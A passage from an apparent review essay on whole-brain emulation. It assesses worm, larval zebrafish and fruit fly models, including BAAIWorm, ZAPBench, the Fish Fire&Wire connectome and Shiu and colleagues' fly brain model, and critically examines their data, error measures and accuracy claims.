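BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is the most complete attempt so far to join a realistic worm nervous system to a body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains 136 neurons, or 45% of the worm's total. Each has a realistic branching shape divided into segments under two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. The modellers checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings from real cells. They grouped the other 131 by function and inferred their electrical properties from those groups.

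Zhao and colleagues set the connections by search, as the Hiroshima group did, but fitted them to neural activity instead of behaviour. They adjusted the connections until pairs of neurons in the model rose and fell together as closely as pairs in calcium recordings. They did not require the connections to agree with what biologists know about each neuron's neurotransmitters.

The mean squared error of the fitted correlations was 0.076, so a typical pair was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is reasonable, but the modellers were aiming to match this kind of data, so the fit is weak evidence that the model has the right connections.

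The virtual worm's body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and moves through a simplified fluid in a simulation that runs at 30 frames per second. The neurons receive feedback from what the body encounters, whereas in OpenWorm's version signals ran only from neurons to body. When the modellers placed the virtual worm near food, it approached in a zigzag, as real worms do. The model has been built to reproduce only this behaviour.

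When the modellers removed the neurons' branches, or the synapses or gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well. These interventions are very coarse, and almost any working network would suffer from losing all its synapses. Silencing single neurons, in both the model and living worms, would be a more demanding test.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) models the small group of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the responses with Randi and colleagues' measurements. The model covers only that one circuit, but few other worm models have been tested against single-neuron stimulation.

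### Predicting activity from data alone

Machine-learning models can also learn patterns in the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) combined calcium recordings of 284 worms from eight earlier studies. Some of the worms were crawling, some were held still and some were asleep. They converted all the recordings to steps of two thirds of a second and trained artificial neural networks to predict each neuron's activity one step ahead, using the first half of each recording for training and the second for testing.

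The networks had to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. This is hard because calcium signals change little in two thirds of a second. The rule's error was 0.0354, and a linear model barely improved on it at 0.0353. Only recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of earlier steps, beat it by a larger margin.

Researchers can predict further ahead by feeding a network's prediction back in as its next input and repeating. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the predictions remain accurate for roughly 20 to 30 steps, or up to about 20 seconds. Simeon and colleagues say they fell short of a model that could generate the worm's activity over long periods.

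They also measured how much more data helps. For the best type of network, the error fell with a slope of −0.65 as the training data grew. Zanichelli and colleagues read this as a power law, in which the error E depends on the number of worms N like this:

E(N) ∝ N^(−0.65)

Doubling the number of worms divides the error by 2^0.65, or about 1.57. From this they estimate that predicting 180 steps (two minutes) ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

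One can reproduce that figure by assuming that errors simply add up from step to step. In that case, predicting nine times as far (180 steps instead of 20) with the same final accuracy requires an error at each step that is nine times smaller. The number of worms then has to grow by a factor of

9^(1/0.65) ≈ 29.4

and 29.4 times 284 is about 8,350, close to the published figure.

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. In many systems with feedback, small errors multiply instead of adding up. If an error grew by 5% at every step, it would grow about 2,500-fold over the extra 160 steps, and by the same power law some 47 million worms would be needed. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of thousands.

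The estimate is also doubtful because it extends the slope about thirty-fold beyond the data, which come from experiments with 284 worms or fewer. The error must stop falling at some point, because calcium recordings contain noise that no amount of training can predict. The networks also receive no information about what the worm senses, so they cannot predict from its earlier activity what it will do when it bumps into something.

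If 8,400 is nevertheless about right, recording that many worms would be manageable. At 16 minutes per worm, the length of Atanas and colleagues' recordings, it would take 2,240 hours, or about three months on one microscope running day and night. Preparing the worms and naming their neurons would take much longer.

The result would still be a simulation in the sense used here. No part of these networks corresponds to a particular synapse, and they learn one set of parameters from all the worms together. A more recent model has a similar limitation. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) links neural activity to the worm's changing shape, and its predictions of movement agree well with recordings it was not fitted to. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, its builders treated every neuron as independent of the others once the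 worm's behaviour is known. This makes the problem manageable but leaves out the direct effects of neurons on each other, which an emulation has to reproduce.

### Plans to measure everything

Thirty-seven researchers have proposed a way around these problems, which is to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs. In Haspel, Baker and colleagues' *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), they compare the worm to a microprocessor. Engineers can simulate a chip because they have a list of its transistors and know how each one's output depends on its inputs. Biologists have the list of the worm's neurons but not the second part, which Haspel and colleagues call the input-output function. For neuron i it would look something like this:

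yᵢ(t) = fᵢ(activity of its input cells up to time t, internal state)

The function describes the neuron from outside, so it does not need to represent the cell's ion channels or chemistry. It includes the effects of neuropeptides as well as synapses. If researchers had this function for every neuron and muscle cell, they could connect the functions, attach a simulated body and run the simulation.

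Recordings alone cannot supply these functions, so Haspel and colleagues want experimenters to switch neurons on and off, one at a time and in combination, while recording all the others. Combinations are needed because a neuron may respond only when two of its inputs are active together.

Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons only one at a time, and testing combinations would take much longer. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, testing every pair once would take about 380 hours, and repeating each test ten times would take about 3,800. Testing every group of three once would take about 38,000 hours, or more than four years of continuous recording. The work could be spread across many microscopes and worms, and most groups of three are probably not worth testing, but researchers would need a good way to choose which to test. Zanichelli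 and colleagues report that the project assumes thousands of hours of experiments and that, as of September 2025, nobody had published specific numbers or a funding proposal.

To succeed, the model would have to reproduce the worm's behaviour, and the variation in that behaviour, across a range of conditions, stimuli and perturbations. To get the variation, the modellers would draw each simulated worm's parameters from the range measured across real worms. This is better than using averages, but drawing each parameter separately would miss any correlations between them, which Haspel and colleagues list as an open question.

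Two findings make the proposal harder to carry out than the microprocessor comparison implies. Some worm neurons process different signals in different parts of the cell, so a single output per neuron may not be enough. Many neurons also change their role with the worm's state, so researchers might have to measure the functions again in each state, including in freely moving worms.

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) proposed adding molecular detail. Both signed the 2023 proposal, so their paper extends it but is not independent support for it. They want researchers to stimulate and record a living worm's neurons, then map the wiring and molecules of that same worm. Existing datasets are hard to combine because they come from different worms. For the mapping, they favour expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that ordinary light can reveal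 fine structure and labelled proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that this remains difficult in the worm because its tough outer layer keeps chemicals out.

The purpose of using the same animal is to learn how a neuron's molecules and shape determine what it does. With that knowledge, researchers could predict the input-output functions of neurons they had never recorded. They could test the model by, for example, removing an ion channel from it and comparing the result with a worm gene-edited to lack the same channel.

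A reader asked in the comments why this plan should succeed where OpenWorm did not. The most obvious answer is that OpenWorm had to rely on measurements others had published, while this plan starts by making new ones. It is less clear whether anyone will pay for them. Larson called in 2021 for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research", a reference to the large neuroscience institute in Seattle. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025, the worm had no focused research organisation (an independent body set up to build one scientific tool or dataset).

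### What a worm emulation would show

Of the five steps, the worm is furthest ahead in wiring. Researchers have about ten reconstructions of its brain or its main tangle of nerve fibres, two connectomes of whole animals and one that is nearly complete, which is more than for any other species. No recording of a single worm has reached 90% of its neurons. Randi and colleagues covered 186 of the 188 head neurons, but only by combining many animals. Models can predict some seconds of neural activity, as well as crawling movements, outside the data they were fitted to. One model moves a simulated body through one behaviour. No model has preserved anything an individual worm learned. Because these models combine data from many worms, they could not pass Kaufman's test, which uses two groups trained in opposite ways.

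A full emulation of the worm would probably be most valuable for showing which biological details it needed. Zanichelli and colleagues think the worm may be the only current laboratory animal for which extremely detailed models are possible. Applying the detail-first strategy to a working model, for example by removing its neuropeptides or gap junctions, would give the first direct evidence for any nervous system of how much detail a model can leave out.

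Some of the answers would apply only to worms. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (2018) notes that the worm lacks the molecular machinery for conventional action potentials. If a worm model worked without tracking millisecond-scale events, that would not show that a mouse model could. The slowness of calcium signals is also less of a handicap in an animal whose neurons mostly do not spike, so a method that worked on calcium recordings from the worm could fail on those from a fly.

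Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptide signalling by diffusion may suit the worm because it is so small, and that in larger brains these signals might be slower, weaker or more local. If so, the worm is unusually hard to emulate from its wiring, and the failure to emulate it that way is weaker evidence about bigger animals than critics assume. It would be rash to rely on this, however, because mammals also use neuropeptides and nobody has measured their effects across a whole mammalian brain.

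The worm's simplicity also limits what can be learned from it. Haspel and colleagues point out that one neuron in a rodent's cortex receives inputs from thousands of others, about as many connections as the worm has in total. The worm also has no clear counterpart to many higher cognitive functions.

Researchers could build a very good model of a worm by stimulating every neuron and measuring input-output functions, but, as with emulating a zebrafish from recordings, the method would not carry over to a human brain. A model built from a dead worm's wiring and molecules that matched the responses recorded while that worm was alive would be much better evidence about when a human brain could be emulated. Boyden and Körding's plan would allow someone to attempt such a model.

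## The larval zebrafish, whose brain can be recorded almost whole

Boyden and Körding want to record a living worm's neurons and then map the wiring of that same worm. Researchers at Google, Harvard and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia have done much of this in a vertebrate. They filmed the brain of a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours while it reacted to moving patterns, then sliced the brain and photographed it under an electron microscope. In 2026 they released a draft wiring map of what is almost certainly the same fish. Nobody seems to have published a model that uses the map to predict the recorded activity, but these data make it possible to try this for the first time in a vertebrate.

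### What the fish adds to the worm and the fly

According to Google's *How we built one of the most ambitious datasets in brain activity research*, the team picked the zebrafish because it is a vertebrate whose whole brain is small enough to record. Newly hatched zebrafish are also almost entirely transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to observe neurons deep inside a live animal.

Fish neurons spike, so a model of the fish has to represent events that last about a millisecond, which a worm model may be able to ignore. Studying the fish can also help show which difficulties in modeling worms are specific to worms. For example, Randi and colleagues suggested that neuropeptides diffusing between cells might matter less in larger animals, and the larva's brain has about forty times the volume of a worm's entire body.

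Researchers cannot pool measurements from many fish as they do from many worms, because they can usually match only brain regions and cell types between fish, not single neurons. To model one brain, they therefore need wiring and activity from the same animal. The fruit fly has finished wiring maps, but recordings of single neurons cover much less of its brain than they do in larval zebrafish.

The larva's main drawback is its age. A six-day-old fish has had little time to learn and its brain is still growing, so even a very good model of it would be weak evidence about whether long-term memory can be emulated.

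### Calcium and voltage recordings

In light-sheet microscopy, a thin sheet of laser light enters the fish's head from the side and illuminates one slice of the brain at a time while a camera looks down from above. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) used this method with a calcium marker to create *ZAPBench*, a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Their microscope scanned 72 slices, 4 micrometres apart, every 914 milliseconds. The brain changed shape during the session, so they wrote software to warp each image until the neurons lined up again. They labelled about 2,000 neurons by hand to train a program that found the rest, for a total of 71,721.

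That could be anywhere from about half to more than 90% of the brain, because estimates of how many neurons a larva has differ by almost a factor of two. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of 78,000, which would put the coverage at 92%. With the usual round figure of 100,000, it would be 72%. The new wiring map has about 140,000 neurons according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the project's home page, which would make the coverage only 51%. The 140,000 figure probably deserves the most weight, since it seems to be a count of the same animal's cells. But the map extends into the sense organs, so some of those neurons may lie outside the region that the microscope covered.

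The recording is also slow. At one image every 914 milliseconds, it blurs together everything that happens in nearly a second.

Voltage imaging is the obvious remedy. It uses a marker that responds to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can reveal single spikes. But the signal is weak and brief. The voltage marker that Wang and colleagues used changes in brightness by about 10%, while calcium markers often brighten by more than 50%. Because the signal is brief, the microscope has to return to every neuron hundreds of times a second. Moving a heavy lens up and down that fast is impractical, so the group kept the lens still and shifted the focus with a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram. This let them scan 30 slices 200.8 times a second.

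The researchers got usable signals from between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons in each of four fish, which they estimated was at most about a quarter of the brain. They missed some neurons that lay in the shadow of the eyes or in tissue that blurred the light. They excluded others because blood cells drifting through the light sheet cast moving stripes that could be mistaken for spikes. Muscle contractions also corrupted the signals, so the researchers paralysed the fish.

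The recording still missed many spikes, because the marker reacts and recovers in about half a millisecond but the microscope images each slice only every 5 milliseconds. To estimate the loss, the group recorded a single slice at 1,000 images a second, kept every fifth image, and found that 30% of the spikes were missing. The true loss could be larger, because the faster recording may also have missed some spikes. A slower marker would reduce the loss. In simulations with one called ASAP5-Kv, keeping every fifth image preserved 99.7% of the spikes, although the group would still need a version as bright as the marker they used.

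| | Calcium imaging (Lueckmann and colleagues) | Voltage imaging (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fish | 71,721 | 12,935–19,039 |
| Time between images | 914 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Length of recording | About 2 hours | Mostly 35 seconds, once 200 seconds |
| State of the fish | Head fixed, tail free | Paralysed |
| Number of fish | 1 | 4 |

When Wang and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on the fish, neurons in the optic tectum, a large visual area, fired in a sequence that took about 200 milliseconds. Neurons near the outer edge tended to fire before those near the middle, on both sides of the brain in three fish and on one side in the fourth. The slower calcium recording would miss this order because the entire sequence would fit between two images.

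For now, modellers have to choose between recordings that cover most of the brain but are too slow, and voltage recordings that are roughly fast enough but cover only a small part of it. The voltage recordings are also short. The marker loses half its brightness after about 210 seconds of imaging, so a two-hour session like the one behind ZAPBench is not yet possible.

### Predicting the next half minute

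ZAPBench uses the calcium recording to test how well models forecast brain activity. Each model is given a stretch of the fish's brain activity and has to predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 images, or about 29 seconds. The stretch is 4 images (under 4 seconds) in the short version of the task and 256 images (nearly 4 minutes) in the long version. Models may also use what the fish was shown, including the patterns shown during the predicted period.

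During the recording the fish went through nine conditions in virtual reality. In one, stripes drifted forwards beneath it, and it swam as if against a current. The researchers measured how hard it was trying to swim from electrical signals in its tail and moved the stripes accordingly. They also varied how far the stripes moved for a given effort, so the fish had to adjust how hard it tried. In another condition, light and dark images alternated every 30 seconds for ten minutes.

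The benchmark splits eight of the conditions by time, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. It reserves the ninth, TAXIS (presumably phototaxis, or swimming towards light), entirely for testing. This is a harder and more interesting test, because a model that has only memorised the brain's responses to familiar patterns should do badly on an unfamiliar one.

The score is the mean absolute error. For predictions h images ahead, it is

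MAE(h) = (1 / (|T| · N)) Σₜ Σₙ |Âₙ(t+h) − Aₙ(t+h)|

Here Aₙ is the measured activity of neuron n, Âₙ is the predicted activity, N is the number of neurons, and T is the set of moments from which the model forecasts. A lower value is better. Lueckmann and colleagues compared every model with two rules that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts each neuron's average response from the previous times the fish saw the same part of the same pattern.

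Most of the neural networks beat both rules, but the second, looking up the average response, was surprisingly hard to beat. On the short task, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it at 32 images ahead. So at least part of what the networks predict is the repetitive effect of the patterns on the screen, which averaging could also capture.

With the long context, the neural networks all performed about equally well, including a very simple one that predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's own past, using the same formula for every neuron. Letting a model combine information across neurons brought no clear improvement. This is the most important finding for emulation, and it is discouraging because a brain works by neurons influencing one another. A model that leaves out this influence cannot be an emulation, however low its error. The simple model may capture little more than how quickly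 calcium signals tend to rise and fade.

There are at least two possible reasons why combining neurons didn't help. The slow calcium signal may wash out the information, or there may be too many possible connections to learn from one recording. A linear model that predicts one neuron from all the others has 71,720 unknown connection strengths, and the recording has only 7,879 images, so the data leave most of the strengths undetermined. Lueckmann and colleagues see the unused information as an opportunity and expect the wiring map to help.

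One model did use spatial information. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on the three-dimensional video itself, without first reducing it to one activity trace per neuron. The network outperformed the models that use those traces. In ZAPBench's comparison, its advantage was largest for the very next image on the short task, and on the unfamiliar TAXIS condition it led only at that first step. Its inputs are points in the image instead of neurons, so it's even further from an emulation than the models it beat.

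The error measure favours cautious guesses. Suppose a neuron is active in three windows out of ten and nothing in the data reveals which three. Predicting silence every time gives the lowest average error, 0.3 if a burst counts as 1 and silence as 0. A model that produced bursts at the right rate but at random times would score worse, at 0.42, though its activity would look much more like a real brain's. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding scores for probabilistic forecasts and for the realism of the predicted activity.

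Some error is unavoidable because synapses release their chemicals partly at random, the fish has internal states that the microscope doesn't record, and the researchers did not control what it smelled or heard. Nobody knows how close the existing models are to the lowest possible error.

### Models that link neurons to behaviour

ZAPBench covers the whole brain without explaining any behaviour. Two other projects went the opposite way and explained one behaviour each.

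In 2024 Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in the larva's brainstem and built a network model directly from the part that controls eye movements. The model's predictions of how neurons respond to eye position agreed statistically with calcium recordings, which is a weaker result than a neuron-by-neuron match. Still, wiring from a vertebrate predicted neural activity in this case. The circuit was a favourable one, because holding the eyes still is a simple task that theorists had studied for decades.

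The simZFish of Liu and colleagues, also from 2024, has a simulated body in simulated water. It holds its position in a current as real larvae do, by swimming along with the scene it sees moving beneath it. Its network is based on experiments on this one reflex, not on a connectome. The model is useful for studying how the body and the circuit work together, but it would need many more circuits before anyone could compare it with a whole fish.

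*Correlative light and electron microscopy reveals the fine circuit structure underlying evidence accumulation* has already compared wiring and activity within one animal, on a small scale. It combines calcium recordings with electron microscopy of the same tissue, in the front part of the larva's hindbrain. Evidence accumulation means adding up unclear visual information over time before acting on it. The researchers found types of neuron, recognisable by their shape, whose activity patterns correspond to different roles in that computation. If that holds more widely, modellers could guess part of what a neuron does from its shape, as any emulation from a dead brain would require.

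### The wiring maps in 2026

Two whole-brain wiring datasets matter here, and each has something that the other lacks.

Harvard University and Google have released Fish1, a dataset from a seven-day-old larva. It contains 187,053 cell bodies from the brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of neurons, and anyone can help to correct it online. The researchers also used a light microscope to photograph chemical labels in the same fish. The labels mark 26,915 cells that use the transmitter glutamate, which usually excites other neurons, and 14,510 that make GABA, which usually inhibits them. So for about 41,000 cells, modellers have a good idea of whether the connections excite or inhibit, which the early worm modellers had to guess. According to Google Research's *Open datasets*, Fish1 includes several complete circuits but is not a comprehensive map of the brain. It has no recording of the fish's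 brain activity.

The other dataset is Fish Fire&Wire, which has both the wiring and the activity of one six-day-old fish. This is very probably the ZAPBench fish, because the age, the institutions and several of the tasks match, and many of the same people worked on both datasets. But Janelia doesn't say so in its description, and Google lists the two separately in its catalogue and still describes the mapping of the ZAPBench fish as under way.

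When Google Research (2025) announced ZAPBench, it was still producing the connectome of the fish used in the benchmark, and in late 2025 the map was expected to take about another year. A forecast of "a zebrafish connectome by the end of 2026" could reasonably be judged right or wrong, depending on whether a draft that still needs correction counts. Google says the team finished the draft in 2026 and now calls the map, Fire&Wire, the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. Janelia says the work is not yet complete and that correcting it will take about 35 person-years. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called the release a "preliminary version" and described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

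Thirty-five person-years of correction is modest for a brain of this size. At 2,000 working hours a year, it comes to 70,000 hours, or about half an hour per neuron.

Laboratories can ask for the current draft, but they must agree not to submit papers or preprints that use it before 1 December 2027, so outside groups are unlikely to publish models soon. The project's own members have begun to use the data. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026), a conference poster, reports that the team has matched activity to wiring for most of the brain's neurons and is checking existing ideas about particular circuits, such as those that keep the eyes steady when the head moves. The poster reports no prediction of activity across the whole brain.

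### What a same-animal test could show

Measured against the five steps, the larval zebrafish has a draft connectome that still contains errors. A calcium recording covers between half and nine tenths of its neurons, so the second step is nearly, and possibly fully, done. Models predict activity in data they were not fitted to, up to half a minute ahead, but often not much better than simple averages do. A simulated body performs one behaviour. No model keeps anything an individual fish learned, although the recorded fish adapted its swimming during the session.

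The wiring could now help with the shortage of data that limits ZAPBench's models. Fish1 has about 30 million synapses and 180,000 cell bodies, or roughly 170 synapses per cell. If a model only has to find strengths for connections that exist, each neuron has perhaps a couple of hundred unknowns instead of 71,720, and the 7,879 images might be enough to pin them down. (Successive images resemble each other, so they contain less information than their number suggests.)

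To learn anything from such a model, researchers would have to test whether it beats both the existing networks, which don't use the wiring, and a copy of itself with shuffled connections. The shuffled copy matters because any rule that cuts the number of unknowns might improve the forecasts a little. A stricter test would hide the recordings of some neurons completely and have the model predict them from their wiring and the activity of the rest.

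If the true wiring passed these tests, it would be the best evidence yet that a map of a dead vertebrate's brain contains much of what determined its activity. It would also suggest that the worm, whose wiring predicted its responses to stimulation poorly, is a bad guide to larger animals. The stricter result would matter more for the human case, since nobody can record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. An even better test would be to learn the rules from this fish and predict a second fish's activity from its wiring alone, but that would require another animal with both its wiring mapped and its activity recorded.

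A failure would be much harder to interpret. A signal crosses a synapse in a few milliseconds, so it can pass through more than a hundred synapses in a row between two calcium images, which could hide the effect of any single connection. The draft map also still has mistakes, and the cause could instead be neuromodulators, gap junctions, or the unknown limit on how predictable the fish is. Before taking failure as evidence that wiring isn't enough, one would want to see it persist in a circuit with a fully corrected map, voltage recordings, and knowledge of which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory. If it did, a human project would probably have to measure molecules as well as wiring, which would make the scan considerably harder.

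Even a successful prediction would not fully establish that the model emulates the fish, because the recording is passive and the fish is dead. Nobody can now silence one of its neurons to see whether the model responds the same way. Researchers would have to silence the same type of cell in other living larvae and compare those fish with the model.

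## The fruit fly brain model that predicts behaviour

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled almost a whole fruit fly brain from the wiring of one dead female. They then activated or silenced single cell types in living flies to see whether the flies reacted as the model predicted. Of 164 predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. This is probably the best evidence from any animal that a wiring map and a very simple neuron model can predict what particular neurons do, but it covers only a few reflexes.

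### One fly's wiring

The wiring came from FlyWire, an online project for tracing the fly's neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished map, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images that another group had made public. Fly laboratories then corrected the tracings of the neurons they were interested in, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron, close to the estimate for the zebrafish.

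When the team proofread 826 neurons a second time, the two versions had an agreement score of 99.2% by volume. The software detected about 130 million synapses, and the proofreaders traced 94% of the sending sides to a neuron but only 45% of the receiving sides, most of which are on fine twigs. More than half of the detected synapses are therefore missing from the connectome. Because the losses vary from region to region, they can also distort the relative strengths of connections.

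Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses, which removes many false ones. They report that the strong connections largely match those in an earlier, partial map of another fly, so a model built from one fly's wiring can reasonably make predictions about others. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells and whose main neurons vary a lot between individuals.

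Other researchers had used software to predict from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, and so whether its connections are likely to excite or inhibit. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) described a forerunner of Shiu's model that had only 20,089 neurons and whose connections had to be predicted from images of separate cells.

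### How the model works

Shiu and colleagues represent every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. For neuron i, with voltage vᵢ and total synaptic input gᵢ, the equations are

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T_m

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

When another neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps after a short delay by

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × W_syn

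The sign is positive if neuron j's predicted transmitter is acetylcholine and negative if it is GABA or glutamate. The model also treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (about 7% of the total) as excitatory, which is a crude approximation of neuromodulation.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold for firing | −45 mV |
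| Membrane time constant, T_m (10 kΩ cm² × 2 µF/cm²) | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input, τ | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Strength of one synapse, W_syn | 0.275 mV |

All of these values except W_syn came from earlier fly recordings and models. The researchers chose W_syn so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second (100 Hz), a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

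The arithmetic for a single neuron is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the neuron is at rest and receives one spike through ten excitatory synapses, so that g jumps to w = 10 × 0.275 = 2.75 mV. Solving the equations gives, with t in milliseconds,

v(t) − V_rest = (w/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage change peaks at 0.157w, or 0.43 mV, after 9.2 milliseconds. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the spike raises the neuron's voltage only 6% of the way to firing. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire without other input.

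Neurons usually fire because many spikes arrive close together. If one sending neuron fires at 100 Hz, the average value of g is w × rate × τ = 2.75 × 100 × 0.005, or 1.375 mV. Five such senders give an average of 6.9 mV, just below the threshold. Six give 8.25 mV, which would make the neuron fire about 22 times a second if the input were perfectly smooth. Adding one inhibitory sender of the same strength brings the average back to 6.9 mV and silences the neuron, except for occasional spikes when several inputs coincide.

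If the neuron had been at rest, the inhibitory sender would have lowered its voltage by about 1.4 mV without affecting the rest of the brain, because the neuron would already have been silent. Every neuron in the model is silent until the researchers stimulate something, so inhibition can only cancel activity they have started.

The model has about 127,400 neurons because Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from that version are light-sensing cells. Computing power is not a serious obstacle at this size. Simulating one second of brain activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the fly connectome on a chip that imitates spiking neurons.

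### Feeding and grooming in real flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to 45 neurons at the lowest rate (10 Hz) and 455 at the highest (200 Hz). Even at the highest rate, less than 0.4% of the neurons in the simulation were active, though it contains almost the whole brain. The active neurons included MN9 and three other proboscis motor neurons.

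The researchers then activated the responding neurons one at a time in the model, and silenced them one at a time during sugar stimulation, to find which ones affected MN9. They did the same in living flies with light-sensitive proteins, using red light to activate a cell type and green light to silence one, and watched whether the proboscis moved. They also used calcium imaging to check whether particular cells responded.

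The most convincing results are those that a biologist would not have guessed. For example, earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to the fly's attraction to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead inhibit feeding, but less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. In real flies, activating either group reduced the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter neurons stopped the response to strong sugar.

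Another example comes from the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a cell that triggers this grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Those counts suggest that both groups should excite aBN1. The model predicted that only JO-CE would excite it strongly, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. In the model, silencing three inhibitory neurons lets JO-F excite aBN1 too, but the research team had not tested this in flies.

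### What the 91% counts

Almost all of the 164 predictions are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether activating it makes MN9 fire at all. If most of the true answers are "no", always answering "no" will score well. For several of the tests, the paper gives enough detail to compare the model's score with that of a constant answer. The last column below shows the score from giving the same answer every time, using whichever answer scores better.

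| Question tested in flies | Model right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Do ten known feeding cell types respond to sugar? | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Does activating each of those ten extend the proboscis? | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Does activating each of 106 cell types in the feeding region do so? | 101 of 106 | 92 of 106 |
| Does silencing each of eleven cell types weaken the response to water? | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 |

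The 106 cell types make up most of the 164 predictions. Only 14 of these types made the flies lift the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, compared with the model's 95%. This comparison understates how well the model identified the types that worked. It predicted that 11 types would cause the response, and 10 of them did. Eleven types picked at random would typically have included one or two that worked, and the chance of getting ten or more is less than one in a billion. The model missed four types that worked in flies.

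Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that most cell types in this screen had no effect, and report 84% accuracy when the screen is excluded. Excluding it leaves 58 predictions, about 49 of them correct. They do not report how many of the true answers in that group were "yes" and how many were "no", so we cannot calculate a chance level to compare with the overall 91%.

The first two rows contain only cells already known to take part in feeding, so always predicting "yes" would give a perfect score. The results are still some evidence for the model because so few of its neurons respond to sugar at all. The researchers had identified these cells in their own earlier work, so they knew the answers before they built the model, but with only one adjustable number they had little room to fit it to those answers.

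They also had to decide how to treat glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. They assumed that it always inhibits, as earlier experiments and models suggested. When they assumed the opposite, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%. Other changes had little effect. Accuracy was 85% with W_syn lowered by 30% and 88% with it raised by 30%.

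It is harder to tell how much a simple measure of wiring distance would have got right, because Shiu and colleagues do not compare the model with a rule such as "cells two steps from a sugar neuron will respond". They do compare it with versions that have randomly shuffled connection weights. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real weights, and in 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

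That comparison is biased towards the real wiring, because the researchers had set W_syn so that sugar would fire MN9 through the real connections, and the shuffled brains apparently used the same value. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) finds that such comparisons can mislead. In a model of learning in the mushroom body, the real output wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a scrambled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from real flies, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. Other advantages of the real wiring, such as the benefit of separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment, held in every version of the test.

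Liu did not retest the feeding circuit. A fairer control for that circuit would retune W_syn in each shuffled brain until sugar made MN9 fire, then count how many of the other predictions that brain got right. Most shuffled brains would probably do badly, since they could get the bitter, water and grooming results right only by chance, but nobody seems to have checked.

### The same settings in a second fly

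In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took a map of another female fly, which includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, and simulated its 172,433 neurons with Shiu's equations and parameter values. After writing down what would count as success, they stimulated 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known. To count as a success, a pathway also had to fail in a rewired copy of the network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but changed partners.

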